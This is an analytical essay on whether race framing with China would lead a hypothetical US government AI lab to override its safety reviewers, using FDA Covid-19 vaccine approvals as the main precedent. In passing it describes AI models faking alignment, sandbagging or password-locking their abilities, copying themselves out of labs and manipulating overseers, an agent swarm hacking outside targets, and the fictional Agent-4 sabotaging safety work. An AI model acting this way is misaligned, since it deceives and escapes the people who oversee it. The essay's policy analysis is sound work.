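# Whether race framing would push a government AI lab to deploy prematurely

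## What a government AI lab would be, and how emergency drug approval works

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems in the United States and decide when to deploy them. Several proposals since 2024 would move some or all of this work to the federal government. The furthest-reaching would create a government AI lab to build the most advanced systems under direct state control. The lab would answer to elected leaders rather than investors, and those leaders would have direct authority over its safety staff.

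Suppose a lab of this kind has finished a new system. The officials or scientists who judge whether it is safe enough to use reject it and ask for four more months of tests. The president's advisers say that China will have an equally strong system in weeks. The reviewers, the advisers and whoever decides whether to deploy the system all work for the president.

Nobody has observed race framing push a government AI lab to deploy prematurely. The closest American precedent is the White House's dealings over Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021 with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines and vaccines may go on the market. The FDA's scientists had written down the evidence they needed, and their political superiors wanted a faster answer. The match is imperfect because the FDA mostly faced emergency framing, which presents a decision as a response to a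 national emergency that justifies lower or faster standards. The president in the example hears race framing, which presents a decision as a contest with a rival state in which delay means losing. A real president would probably hear both.

### From contracts to full state control

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Congress created the twelve-member commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. The request was the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*. The report defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human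 minds at every task. This definition is loose, because the first condition is much easier to meet than the second.

The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to fund them. It also recommended that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for an order, so that suppliers fill those orders before other customers' orders. Neither step provides for a safety review. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on all 32 recommendations at once, so the vote is weak evidence of enthusiasm for this one.

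Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the program's form to the executive branch. He cited the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, which he said were also contracts with industry. When Axios asked about the danger that humans could lose control of such systems, he replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that people would have to confront risks along the way.

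Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an October 2026 commentary, draws the opposite lesson from the same precedent. It argues that the US government began and oversaw the whole bomb project but has no comparable role in AI today. Both descriptions of the Manhattan Project are right. Companies ran much of its plant under contract, but the Army directed them and the president decided on the use of the bomb. The existence of a contract therefore matters much less than whether its terms leave the decision to use a system with the company or move it to the government.

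The government could also own part of an AI lab. In June 2026 President Trump said that it might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund", OpenAI would donate shares to the government. Anthropic did not join. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, noted the unusual agreement between Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders on partial government ownership. But shareholders do not ordinarily decide whether a model has passed its safety tests, and an equity stake alone would not give the president authority over a company's reviewers.

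In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a government that centralizes AGI development in a single project under its direct control, and describes how this could happen without formal nationalization. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that the national defense requires, and control the distribution of essential materials and services. A government that used the second power to take up most of the available computing capacity would in effect ban anyone else from training a frontier model. A literal reading of the act seems to permit this, but Hastings-Woodhouse adds that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

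Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer argues against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution brings calls for central political management, usually for reasons that include safety and security, and that the United States should refuse them again.

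The risk that a president will overrule safety reviewers is greatest when the government fully controls the lab, because the president can simply give an order. If the government only has a contract with a company or owns shares in it, the safety staff answer to the company, and a president who wants a faster answer has to pressure the company or find another legal means.

### How things stood in December 2026

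As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the US government has built or ordered a frontier AI lab. A classified project could go unnoticed for a time, but the chips, electricity and staff that a frontier lab needs would be hard to hide.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump started by executive order in November 2025 and the Energy Department runs, is the closest thing in name to a government AI lab, but in practice it is a science program. Officials liken its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a long account from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the department picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87. The White House puts the federal commitment above $5 billion. The aim is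 for AI to read literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate instruments, and Huxiu says explicitly that training a larger chatbot is not part of it. AI developers serve as suppliers, and several have committed $2.4 billion in computing power, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece.

Private companies still do frontier AI development, and the government controls it only lightly. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged what he calls self-policing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines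 that officials and companies set on December 3. Each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The administration has also set up new offices, including the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). None of this points to a state lab. When the Justice Department launched its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

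A government AI lab is still hypothetical, and no law sets out who inside one would approve a system for use. The FDA has had a set chain of authority for approving drugs for decades.

### Who decides at the FDA

Philip Krause worked at the FDA from 1991 to 2021 and was deputy director of its vaccines office for the last ten of those years. Krause (2024), *Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D*, describes the agency's review process to a House subcommittee. Each product has a review team of specialists from different disciplines, who each judge part of the manufacturer's data and work under an office director. Most reviews end in broad agreement, and the director settles any disagreements. The director can overrule the whole team, but Krause could not remember this ever happening.

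The center director, one level above the office, oversees several offices with very different products and manages budget, staff and priorities. Krause says the office is the highest level whose judgment of safety and efficacy rests on specialized technical knowledge, but a center director can still overrule it for any reason. Krause thinks the only good reason is almost always that the office has applied its standards inconsistently across products. He adds that the reasons a superior gives for overruling an office are usually perfunctory, so outsiders cannot check them.

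The posts above the center director are political. The president appoints the FDA commissioner with the Senate's consent, and the commissioner reports to the secretary of health and human services, a cabinet member. The law gives the secretary the power to permit a product in an emergency. The secretary has delegated that power to the commissioner, but it can be used only after the secretary declares that circumstances justify it. The White House doesn't sign approvals, but it has other means of influence, the most obvious being the president's power to dismiss both the commissioner and the secretary.

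An advisory committee of outside experts, separate from this line of command, discusses vaccine decisions and votes on them in public. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but going against it is harder because everyone can see the disagreement. The committee is therefore a buffer, meaning a rule, body or practice that discourages overriding a reviewer.

Krause spent his career on the reviewers' side, and his opinion of when a superior should overrule a review team reflects that. His account of who has the power to do so is less open to dispute. Every level above the team can legally approve what the team rejected, but in normal times the upper levels don't use that power.

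### The two legal standards, and the criteria of 2020

The FDA has two ways to allow the use of a vaccine. To get a licence, which is full approval, the manufacturer must show that the vaccine is effective, supply substantial safety data, document how it makes and tests the product, and make it in facilities that the FDA has inspected and approved. An emergency use authorization (EUA) is temporary permission during a declared emergency, and it has a lower standard. It must be reasonable to believe, based on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks.

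In an emergency, the FDA can lawfully authorize drugs under a lower standard that Congress wrote in advance, so a reviewer who applies it is doing the job properly. No such standard exists for AI, so a president who declared an AI emergency would have to set one at the time.

The phrase "may be effective" is vague, so in 2020 the vaccines office set numerical thresholds. It published guidance on licensing Covid-19 vaccines in June, then wrote a second document for EUAs in August and September, which came out in October after the White House had objected and delayed it. A vaccine had to show at least 50% efficacy in its trials, with 95% statistical confidence that the true figure was at least 30%.

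Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents. If 200 people fall ill in the placebo group and 100 in a vaccinated group of the same size, efficacy is 50%. The second number makes it less likely that a vaccine passes by luck. With 200 cases against 100, the 95% range reaches down to about 36%, and the vaccine passes. With 20 cases against 10, the estimate is still 50%, but there are too few cases to rule out that the vaccine does nothing, so it fails. The rule therefore required companies to run large trials, which also produce more safety data, one of the purposes Krause names. Another was to keep out a weak vaccine, which could have made it harder to test a better one.

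The remaining criterion was time. For a licence, the office expected at least six months of safety monitoring. For an EUA, it asked for a median of two months, meaning that half of the participants had to have at least two months of follow-up. A company can reach a statistical target sooner by enrolling more volunteers, but it can't shorten the follow-up, so this criterion most constrained anyone in a hurry. The advisory committee endorsed the EUA criteria at its public meeting on October 22, 2020.

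### What counts as deployment, and as an override

The FDA controls whether a manufacturer can supply a vaccine to the public. A vaccine has no effect while it sits in a warehouse, and even a trial in human volunteers cannot begin until the maker has filed its plans with the FDA, which can stop it. The builders of an AI system, however, can start using it as soon as they finish it. Deployment therefore has to mean putting an AI system to use anywhere, including use inside the lab or the military that the public never sees.

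Hastings-Woodhouse lists what can go wrong before an AI system is released. A thief can steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a system in internal use. The developers can misuse it. A strong enough system could copy itself out of the lab's computers, manipulate the people who oversee it, or speed up AI research until humans can no longer follow what it is doing. Some of these risks are no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, during testing, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked outside targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Townhall traces the industry's calls to slow down to that incident. A government lab that promised to sell nothing to the public would still face this kind of risk, and would be strongly tempted to use its best system internally to build the next one.

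Premature deployment is deployment before the reviewers' own stated criteria are met, whether or not it is a mistake. FDA authorization of a vaccine after one month of follow-up would have been premature even if the vaccine had turned out to be excellent.

An override is a decision by a superior to go ahead against the reviewers' judgment, or to change their criteria, timetable or membership so that they agree. The definition includes the second kind because a superior who shortens the timetable or replaces the panel can end up with a record of unanimous approval. Krause's testimony helps explain why this is worse for outsiders than openly overruling the reviewers. He argues that if politicians owned their decisions, the public would at least know who made them. When agency heads present a political decision as the result of the normal process, doctors and patients can't tell that it was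 political.

All this depends on reviewers having stated their criteria, and in AI they mostly haven't done so as precisely as the FDA. Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed the companies' safety frameworks in September 2025 and found that their thresholds for dangerous capabilities were often vague. Only xAI had named the tests it would use, and it had not said what scores would trigger a response. She wants a government project to make better thresholds an early priority, and to set its reporting thresholds very conservatively until it has them. If there were no such thresholds, a president could press for early use without breaking any equivalent of the two-month rule.

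## The case that leaders would override the reviewers

People who expect a government AI lab to deploy too early think even a careful president would feel pressure to do so, because the pressure comes from the lab's reason for existing.

Barnett and Scher (2025) make this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They describe a "US National Project", in which the government takes more and more direct control of American AI development and races to build systems far smarter than human experts. They think the government is likely to try this, and that it would be very dangerous because rushing would leave "minimal time for caution" and make problems harder to notice. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make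 a race look necessary also make it extremely dangerous.

Both pairs want an international agreement instead of a race, which gives them a reason to describe a national project at its worst. They also write about the project as a whole and pay little attention to its reviewers. They argue that a race would make the project careless, but it takes further argument to show that leaders would override the reviewers.

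### How the pressure would build

The USCC asked for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and a program with that mandate fails if it comes second. The president would probably choose a director who could move fast, and would judge the director by how far the lab was ahead of China. Four more months of tests would count against the director immediately, but a flawed system might not count against anyone for a long time, since Barnett and Scher expect advanced systems to fake good behavior so well that their developers may not know anything is wrong. Barnett and Scher also suggest that civilian advisers, public input and ordinary bureaucracy might make a project race less, but a president in a hurry would be tempted to remove all of them.

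Someone also has to tell the president how close China is. Barnett and Scher say that a strategy of staying ahead depends on measuring the lead accurately, and that this is hard to do. Tests of Chinese models can miss abilities, because a developer can make a model do badly on purpose or lock its best abilities behind a password, and nobody knows how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Officials would also have to rely on estimates of chip production, smuggling and theft. These estimates would probably overstate China's progress, because an official who underestimates it may be blamed for losing the race, while one who overestimates it leads the country to skip some testing.

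The United States has made this mistake before, in the Manhattan Project. Fear of a Nazi atomic bomb drove the project, and the fear was mistaken, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Hitler decided against a sprint in June 1942, after his armaments chief and his physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The American project still ran at full speed for years and continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That July, 70 scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and the United States dropped two in August. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Race framing can't explain all of this, because the country was still at war with Japan.

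China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign that it is, and add that much of the lobbying behind the race story comes from the American tech industry. However, they rely mainly on what China says and does in public, which would not reveal a secret program.

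The president then has to compare defeat by China, which is easy to imagine, with harm from a flawed system, whose probability experts dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang. The three compare a future AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and write that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

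Katzke and Futerman show how this could happen with a rational leader. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. They see a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A leader who thinks these outcomes are equally bad goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. The leader would still go ahead if the reviewers raised their estimate of the risk of losing control to 19%.

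This result depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, disagreed. When he discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

The example also offers only two choices, building the system or not building it, while reviewers may want only a four-month delay. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four months of tests would cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 6% but raise the chance that China gets there first by 3 percentage points. The same leader should now wait, because 6 plus 3 is less than 10. Race framing hides this option by treating delay as losing, so the president weighs the tests against the full 20 points instead of 3.

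Once the president wants to deploy a system, the lab's single chain of command makes it easy to override the reviewers. A superior can replace a reviewer who objects, add people to a panel until the reviewer loses the vote, or rewrite the criteria so that the system meets them. Superiors can overrule the FDA's reviewers too, but the FDA has published criteria and a public advisory committee, and a classified lab might have neither. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing for superintelligence would have to develop it "quickly, in secret, and without public input".

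Leaders would also have an excuse for the secrecy. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, Marsh writes that leaders in a government-backed race can more easily claim that transparency would slow the country down. They could also tell a reviewer who asked for more time that the delay would slow the country down.

### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

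The most detailed account of such a decision is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario describes how leaders could go ahead without anyone giving an order to ignore the safety team, but it is not evidence of what they would do.

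In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses a system named Agent-4 to do its AI research. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For example, when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, almost as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to sabotage those tasks. The researchers want to shelve it until they can finish more tests. Someone leaks their memo to the press, and the White House, already nervous, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an oversight committee of company leaders and government employees.

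The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away, but the problem remains.

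In this scene the committee only has to call the evidence inconclusive, because the researchers had no agreed criteria for it to violate. Nobody fires a reviewer or breaks a rule. The system also never goes on sale, so the public learns of it only through the leak. At one point the White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest, which the staff of a classified project could hardly do in public. OpenBrain's small lead had been a reason to hurry. Later DeepCent falls three months behind and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders treat their bigger lead as a reason to continue. They ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

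AI 2027 has two endings, and in the other one the project slows down and outside researchers help catch the problem. Its stated aim is to predict accurately, not to recommend either path. The vote therefore doesn't strengthen the prediction of an override, because the same people could plausibly have voted the other way on the same evidence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, with Kokotajlo and Larsen again among the authors, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. The proposal would do this partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, whereas a single American project would concentrate it.

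### What nuclear comparisons get wrong

In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons like this are steering AI policy off course. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company can also make a momentous decision alone, but the harm comes later, when people use the released model to, for example, develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a general tool to the public.

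Comparing AI to a bomb could make an override more likely. A bomb in storage does little harm if its guards are careful, and a president may assume the same about an AI system that stays inside the lab. But some of the worst risks come from using the system internally.

The comparison with the bomb also suggests a race with a single finishing line, since a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't. The strategic value of AI increases by degrees, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. If so, a delay of a few months usually loses only a few months' worth of advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider a sudden leap that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that AI would also be hardest to control then, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there would be very little time to invent new ones.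 In either case the reviewers have a good argument for more time, though a president who believed the race was nearly over might not accept it.

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful on one point, the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. A government AI lab would also give the president the final decision on advanced AI.

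### Which premises can be tested

The argument depends on several claims about how leaders and reviewers behave, and past conduct bears on most of them.

| Premise | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Leaders believe that a delay of a few months could lose the race | What US officials have said and done about AI since 2025 |
| Under time pressure, leaders push reviewers to go faster or accept less evidence | The White House's dealings with the FDA in 2020 and 2021 |
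| A classified lab would lack the buffers that protect reviewers elsewhere | The FDA record in part, since it shows which buffers worked but not how they would work in secret |
| Reviewers inside a project tend to lose when they disagree with its leaders | Other government programs that employed their own safety reviewers |
| The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Nothing so far |

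Nobody can test the last premise yet, but the prediction depends on whether leaders believe it, not on whether it is true. The prediction also doesn't require the system to be dangerous, since deployment can be premature even if everything goes well.

The premise about reviewers under time pressure is the easiest to check. The White House got only some of what it wanted from the FDA, which rules out the simplest version of the argument, that pressure from the top always works.

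### Companies race too

One objection is that if a race makes leaders ignore their safety staff, it should also do so at private companies, which compete with China and with one another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no lab can credibly slow down on its own without losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore wanted the government to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. This looks like a reason to avoid races, whoever runs the lab.

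People who make the argument largely accept this. Barnett and Scher compare the national project with a "light-touch" future in which companies stay in charge, and they rate the risk of losing control as high in both. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under the companies, because a central project would spread dangerous systems less. They rate the risks of war and permanent bad government as higher under the national project. These ratings are their own judgments. Marsh thinks a race led by companies would be worse than one led by the government, because without oversight at least one company would very probably rush to build a superintelligence that humans could not control.

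A government lab is harder for outsiders to stop than a private one. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has sometimes slowed companies down. According to *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September opinion column in the Hindustan Times, the administration has reviewed proposed releases since June 2026 and used "a heavy hand" with two Anthropic models. The column also says that leading labs have said since April that they are holding back research models as too dangerous to release, and it attributes their caution to fear of lawsuits.

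A government AI lab would have no separate regulator above it unless Congress created one, and outsiders would find it hard to sue over a classified system they did not know existed. If the lab's leaders decided to deploy early, fewer people could stop them than could stop a company's leaders, though this doesn't make a government lab more likely than a company to want early deployment.

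## The case that a government lab would be more cautious

Some people expect a government AI lab to be less eager than a company to deploy early. They accept that a president would feel pressure from China, but they think companies feel that pressure too, on top of commercial pressure, and that officials have more reason than executives to fear a disaster.

The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He says his main claim is a forecast and not a recommendation, but he also calls a government project "the only sane one" of the options. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he says because he had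 asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, and he then founded an AGI investment fund.

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the USCC's AGI program, fits this position less well than he might seem to. When he told Axios that he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", he was comparing two governments, not a government and a company. He also told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, which is an argument for hurrying.

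### No sales and no investors

A company that holds back a finished model for four months loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival, but a taxpayer-funded lab faces neither loss. Aschenbrenner writes that AI labs are startups "with all the usual commercial incentives", and he doubts their promises to do whatever safety requires when the time comes.

The most detailed evidence comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. Many insiders at AI companies said their leaders would not act on signs that a system was deceiving people, especially under heavy pressure to release something new. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives who fell behind because they had improved security would "lose all their power and chance at glory". The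 Harrises add that the market doesn't fund research on controlling superintelligence, so the government would have to. Their sources are anonymous, and people with complaints are probably more willing to talk, but the incentive they describe is real.

A government AI lab might still have this incentive, because it may need outside investors. The Harrises expected the biggest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. They therefore suggest that investors receive returns from the project, for example from models that it can safely sell. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked also doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. The Harrises propose a partnership with companies, in which the government would only provide high-level supervision and closely monitor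 security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes removing the investors by taking the companies without paying for them. He points to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. As he reads it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. That threshold determines when the government could intervene, so it is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic itself would be. Confiscation would leave the lab with no shareholders to satisfy, but Congress would then have to fund it.

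### One developer instead of several

When several companies have similar systems, the public first faces the danger when the least careful one deploys. Aschenbrenner expects that at least some of them would be "willing to throw safety by the wayside". He wants the leading labs to merge and expects them to do so more or less voluntarily.

A merger could help even if the government were no more careful than the companies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five companies each have a risky system, and that each company's leaders would accept their reviewers' request for a delay 80% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all five wait is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A single project with equally careful leaders would wait 80% of the time. A president under race framing might be much less patient than a chief executive, but the merged project would still be more likely to wait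 than all five companies unless the president's chance of accepting a delay fell below 33%. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true advantage could be smaller.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the nonprofit research group Forethought doubt that the advantage is large. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they agree that one project would mean less racing among Western developers, but "maybe not a lot less". Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make companies safer, because they examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose these benefits, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its mistakes.

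Hadshar and Davidson also expect a centralized project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, so it might build its systems more slowly. It could still rush their final tests, however.

Their most important objection is that if the United States centralizes AI development to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. The merger would end the race among American companies but publicly commit the president to the race with China. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be bad on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, though the two researchers describe this as very uncertain.

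### Security and the lead it protects

A developer six months ahead of its rival can spend four months on tests and still finish first, but it loses that lead if the rival steals the finished model. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its models from a full Chinese espionage effort without help from US intelligence agencies, including extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring and secure sites.

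Harris and Harris go further and argue that the United States has no lead at all until it secures its labs. They toured a data center with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. The Harrises want to secure the labs first and speed up afterwards, because a longer lead gives researchers more time to learn to control the systems. They also want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed uncontrollable. Accurate intelligence would also make it harder for advisers to exaggerate how close China is.

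The Harrises' plan also creates a reason to deploy early. They want the project to actively delay China's progress, and to fold new capabilities "quickly and efficiently" into offensive operations that can gain time. Using a new AI system to sabotage a Chinese lab is deployment, and the reviewers would have to judge that use while the operation waited. The Harrises concede that competition with China would press the project to deploy systems quickly, possibly before anyone had solved the problems of control and deception.

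Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project would be harder to steal from, but that China would try harder to steal and might centralize its own work in response. They can't say whether the lead over China would grow or shrink.

Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that security would make the decision easy. He imagines an official who must choose whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He is "not confident" that a government project would handle this competently. He still trusts the government more than startups, because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government's power. But an order to use an AI system before its tests are finished would probably be legal, so a general couldn't refuse it on those grounds.

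### Why officials fear harm more than delay

If a regulator approves a drug that injures people, the victims can appear on television and Congress can ask who signed the approval. If the regulator delays a good drug, some patients die whom it would have saved, but their families usually don't know that. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than is best for patients.

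Economists have long used this argument to criticize the FDA, and the agency's most famous success shows why officials might behave this way. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to clear the sedative thalidomide without more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, and that year Congress required drug makers to prove their products worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His critics replied that the number had fallen in other countries too.

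More recent figures suggest that the FDA is not habitually slow. Hwang (2026) told a House subcommittee that in 2025 the FDA approved 70% of its novel drugs before any other country did. Of the new cancer drugs that reached the world market from 2007 to 2020, the FDA approved 80% before any other regulator. Hwang partly credits programs that Congress created to speed up reviews. But these figures only compare the FDA with other regulators, who also fear blame, and companies often apply first in the United States because prices are higher there. They do show that a legislature can push back against caution if it wants to.

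People harmed by delay can also organize. At a Senate hearing in 2026, a patient advocate said the FDA had rejected 23 treatments for rare diseases since 2025, and that many of the rejections reversed earlier agreements with the makers, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Like talking to a brick wall'*. SAN's *Physician tells Senate* points out that it is hard to tell whether 23 is unusual, because the FDA didn't routinely publish its rejection letters before 2025. Citeline's *Memo To US FDA* repeats an old drug industry joke that the agency has only two speeds, too fast and too slow. In July 2021 the head of the FDA's drug center faced a House subcommittee after weeks of criticism for approving an Alzheimer's drug too easily.

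For AI, the closest parallel to the drug industry's experience may be nuclear power. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, yet the industry lost the public's trust. They want an open, civilian AGI program modeled on Apollo. The program would invest heavily in safety because a serious accident could destroy the public trust it depends on. They expect a secret military program to increase public suspicion. Their argument for caution works only if the public would find out about an accident.

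### When the president demands speed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that approving early has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, that the public would trace the harm to the responsible official 80% of the time, and that the resulting disgrace is a 100-point penalty for the official. Approving early then has an expected penalty of 4 points. Punishment for delay is a 50-point penalty but happens only 2% of the time, so waiting has an expected penalty of 1 point, and the official waits. A president who publicly demands a faster decision makes punishment for delay more likely by drawing attention to the delay and to whoever is responsible for it.

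If the president names the official on television and threatens dismissal, the official will almost certainly be punished for delay. Waiting now loses the official about 50 points against 4, so the official approves. Secrecy could have the same effect without any threat. If the public would trace the harm to an official at a classified lab only 10% of the time, approving early loses that official half a point, which is less than the loss from waiting.

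Race framing also shifts blame toward officials who move too slowly. Randall Schriver, vice chair of the USCC, told Axios that he would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead" than about a lack of AI regulation. An official who hears this from an adviser to Congress has good reason to fear being blamed if China gets ahead.

Blame also depends on scrutiny. BioCentury's *In an eventful year, Makary hasn't faced Congressional scrutiny* (March 2026) reported that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had largely avoided hearings in his first year with the support of Republican committee chairs. An account from Democratic Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026) alleges that career staff learned of new policies from press releases and that Makary promoted people for their loyalty. According to the patient advocate at the Senate hearing, advisory committee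 meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025. Yet patient groups attacked this same FDA for rejecting too much, so weaker scrutiny doesn't always make an agency faster.

The asymmetry can affect the president too. A president who has publicly demanded speed will find it hard to blame the reviewers for a disaster, particularly if they objected on the record. Fear of blame should therefore restrain a president most when the reviewers can object publicly before the decision, and least when the lab is secret or the harm would appear only after the president has left office.

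### What the position predicts

Nobody in this camp claims that a government AI lab would never deploy early. They claim that it would do so less often than private companies in the same race, so one override wouldn't refute them. Several patterns would count for or against them:

- Reviewers with written criteria should usually hold out against political demands for speed, and their superiors should usually back down. The FDA's record in 2020 and 2021 tests this directly, because the president made his demands in public.
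- Government programs that employ their own safety reviewers should listen to them at least as well as companies do.
- US officials should ask AI companies to slow down more often than they urge them to hurry.
- Leaders who believe they have a comfortable lead should agree to modest delays for testing.

The founding law would offer another way to test whether the lab would be cautious, before it trained any models. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with power from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. She would also let technical staff trigger an emergency pause, and require a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, before each new stage. The Harrises want separate leaders for strategy, security and control to sign off on the most dangerous training runs, and want such checks in place well before anyone needs them.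 If Congress and the president agreed to limits like these, that would show they meant to use some of the lead to improve safety. A law that set a deadline for beating China and left out the limits would be early evidence against the view that a government lab would be more cautious.

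## The case that early deployment could be right

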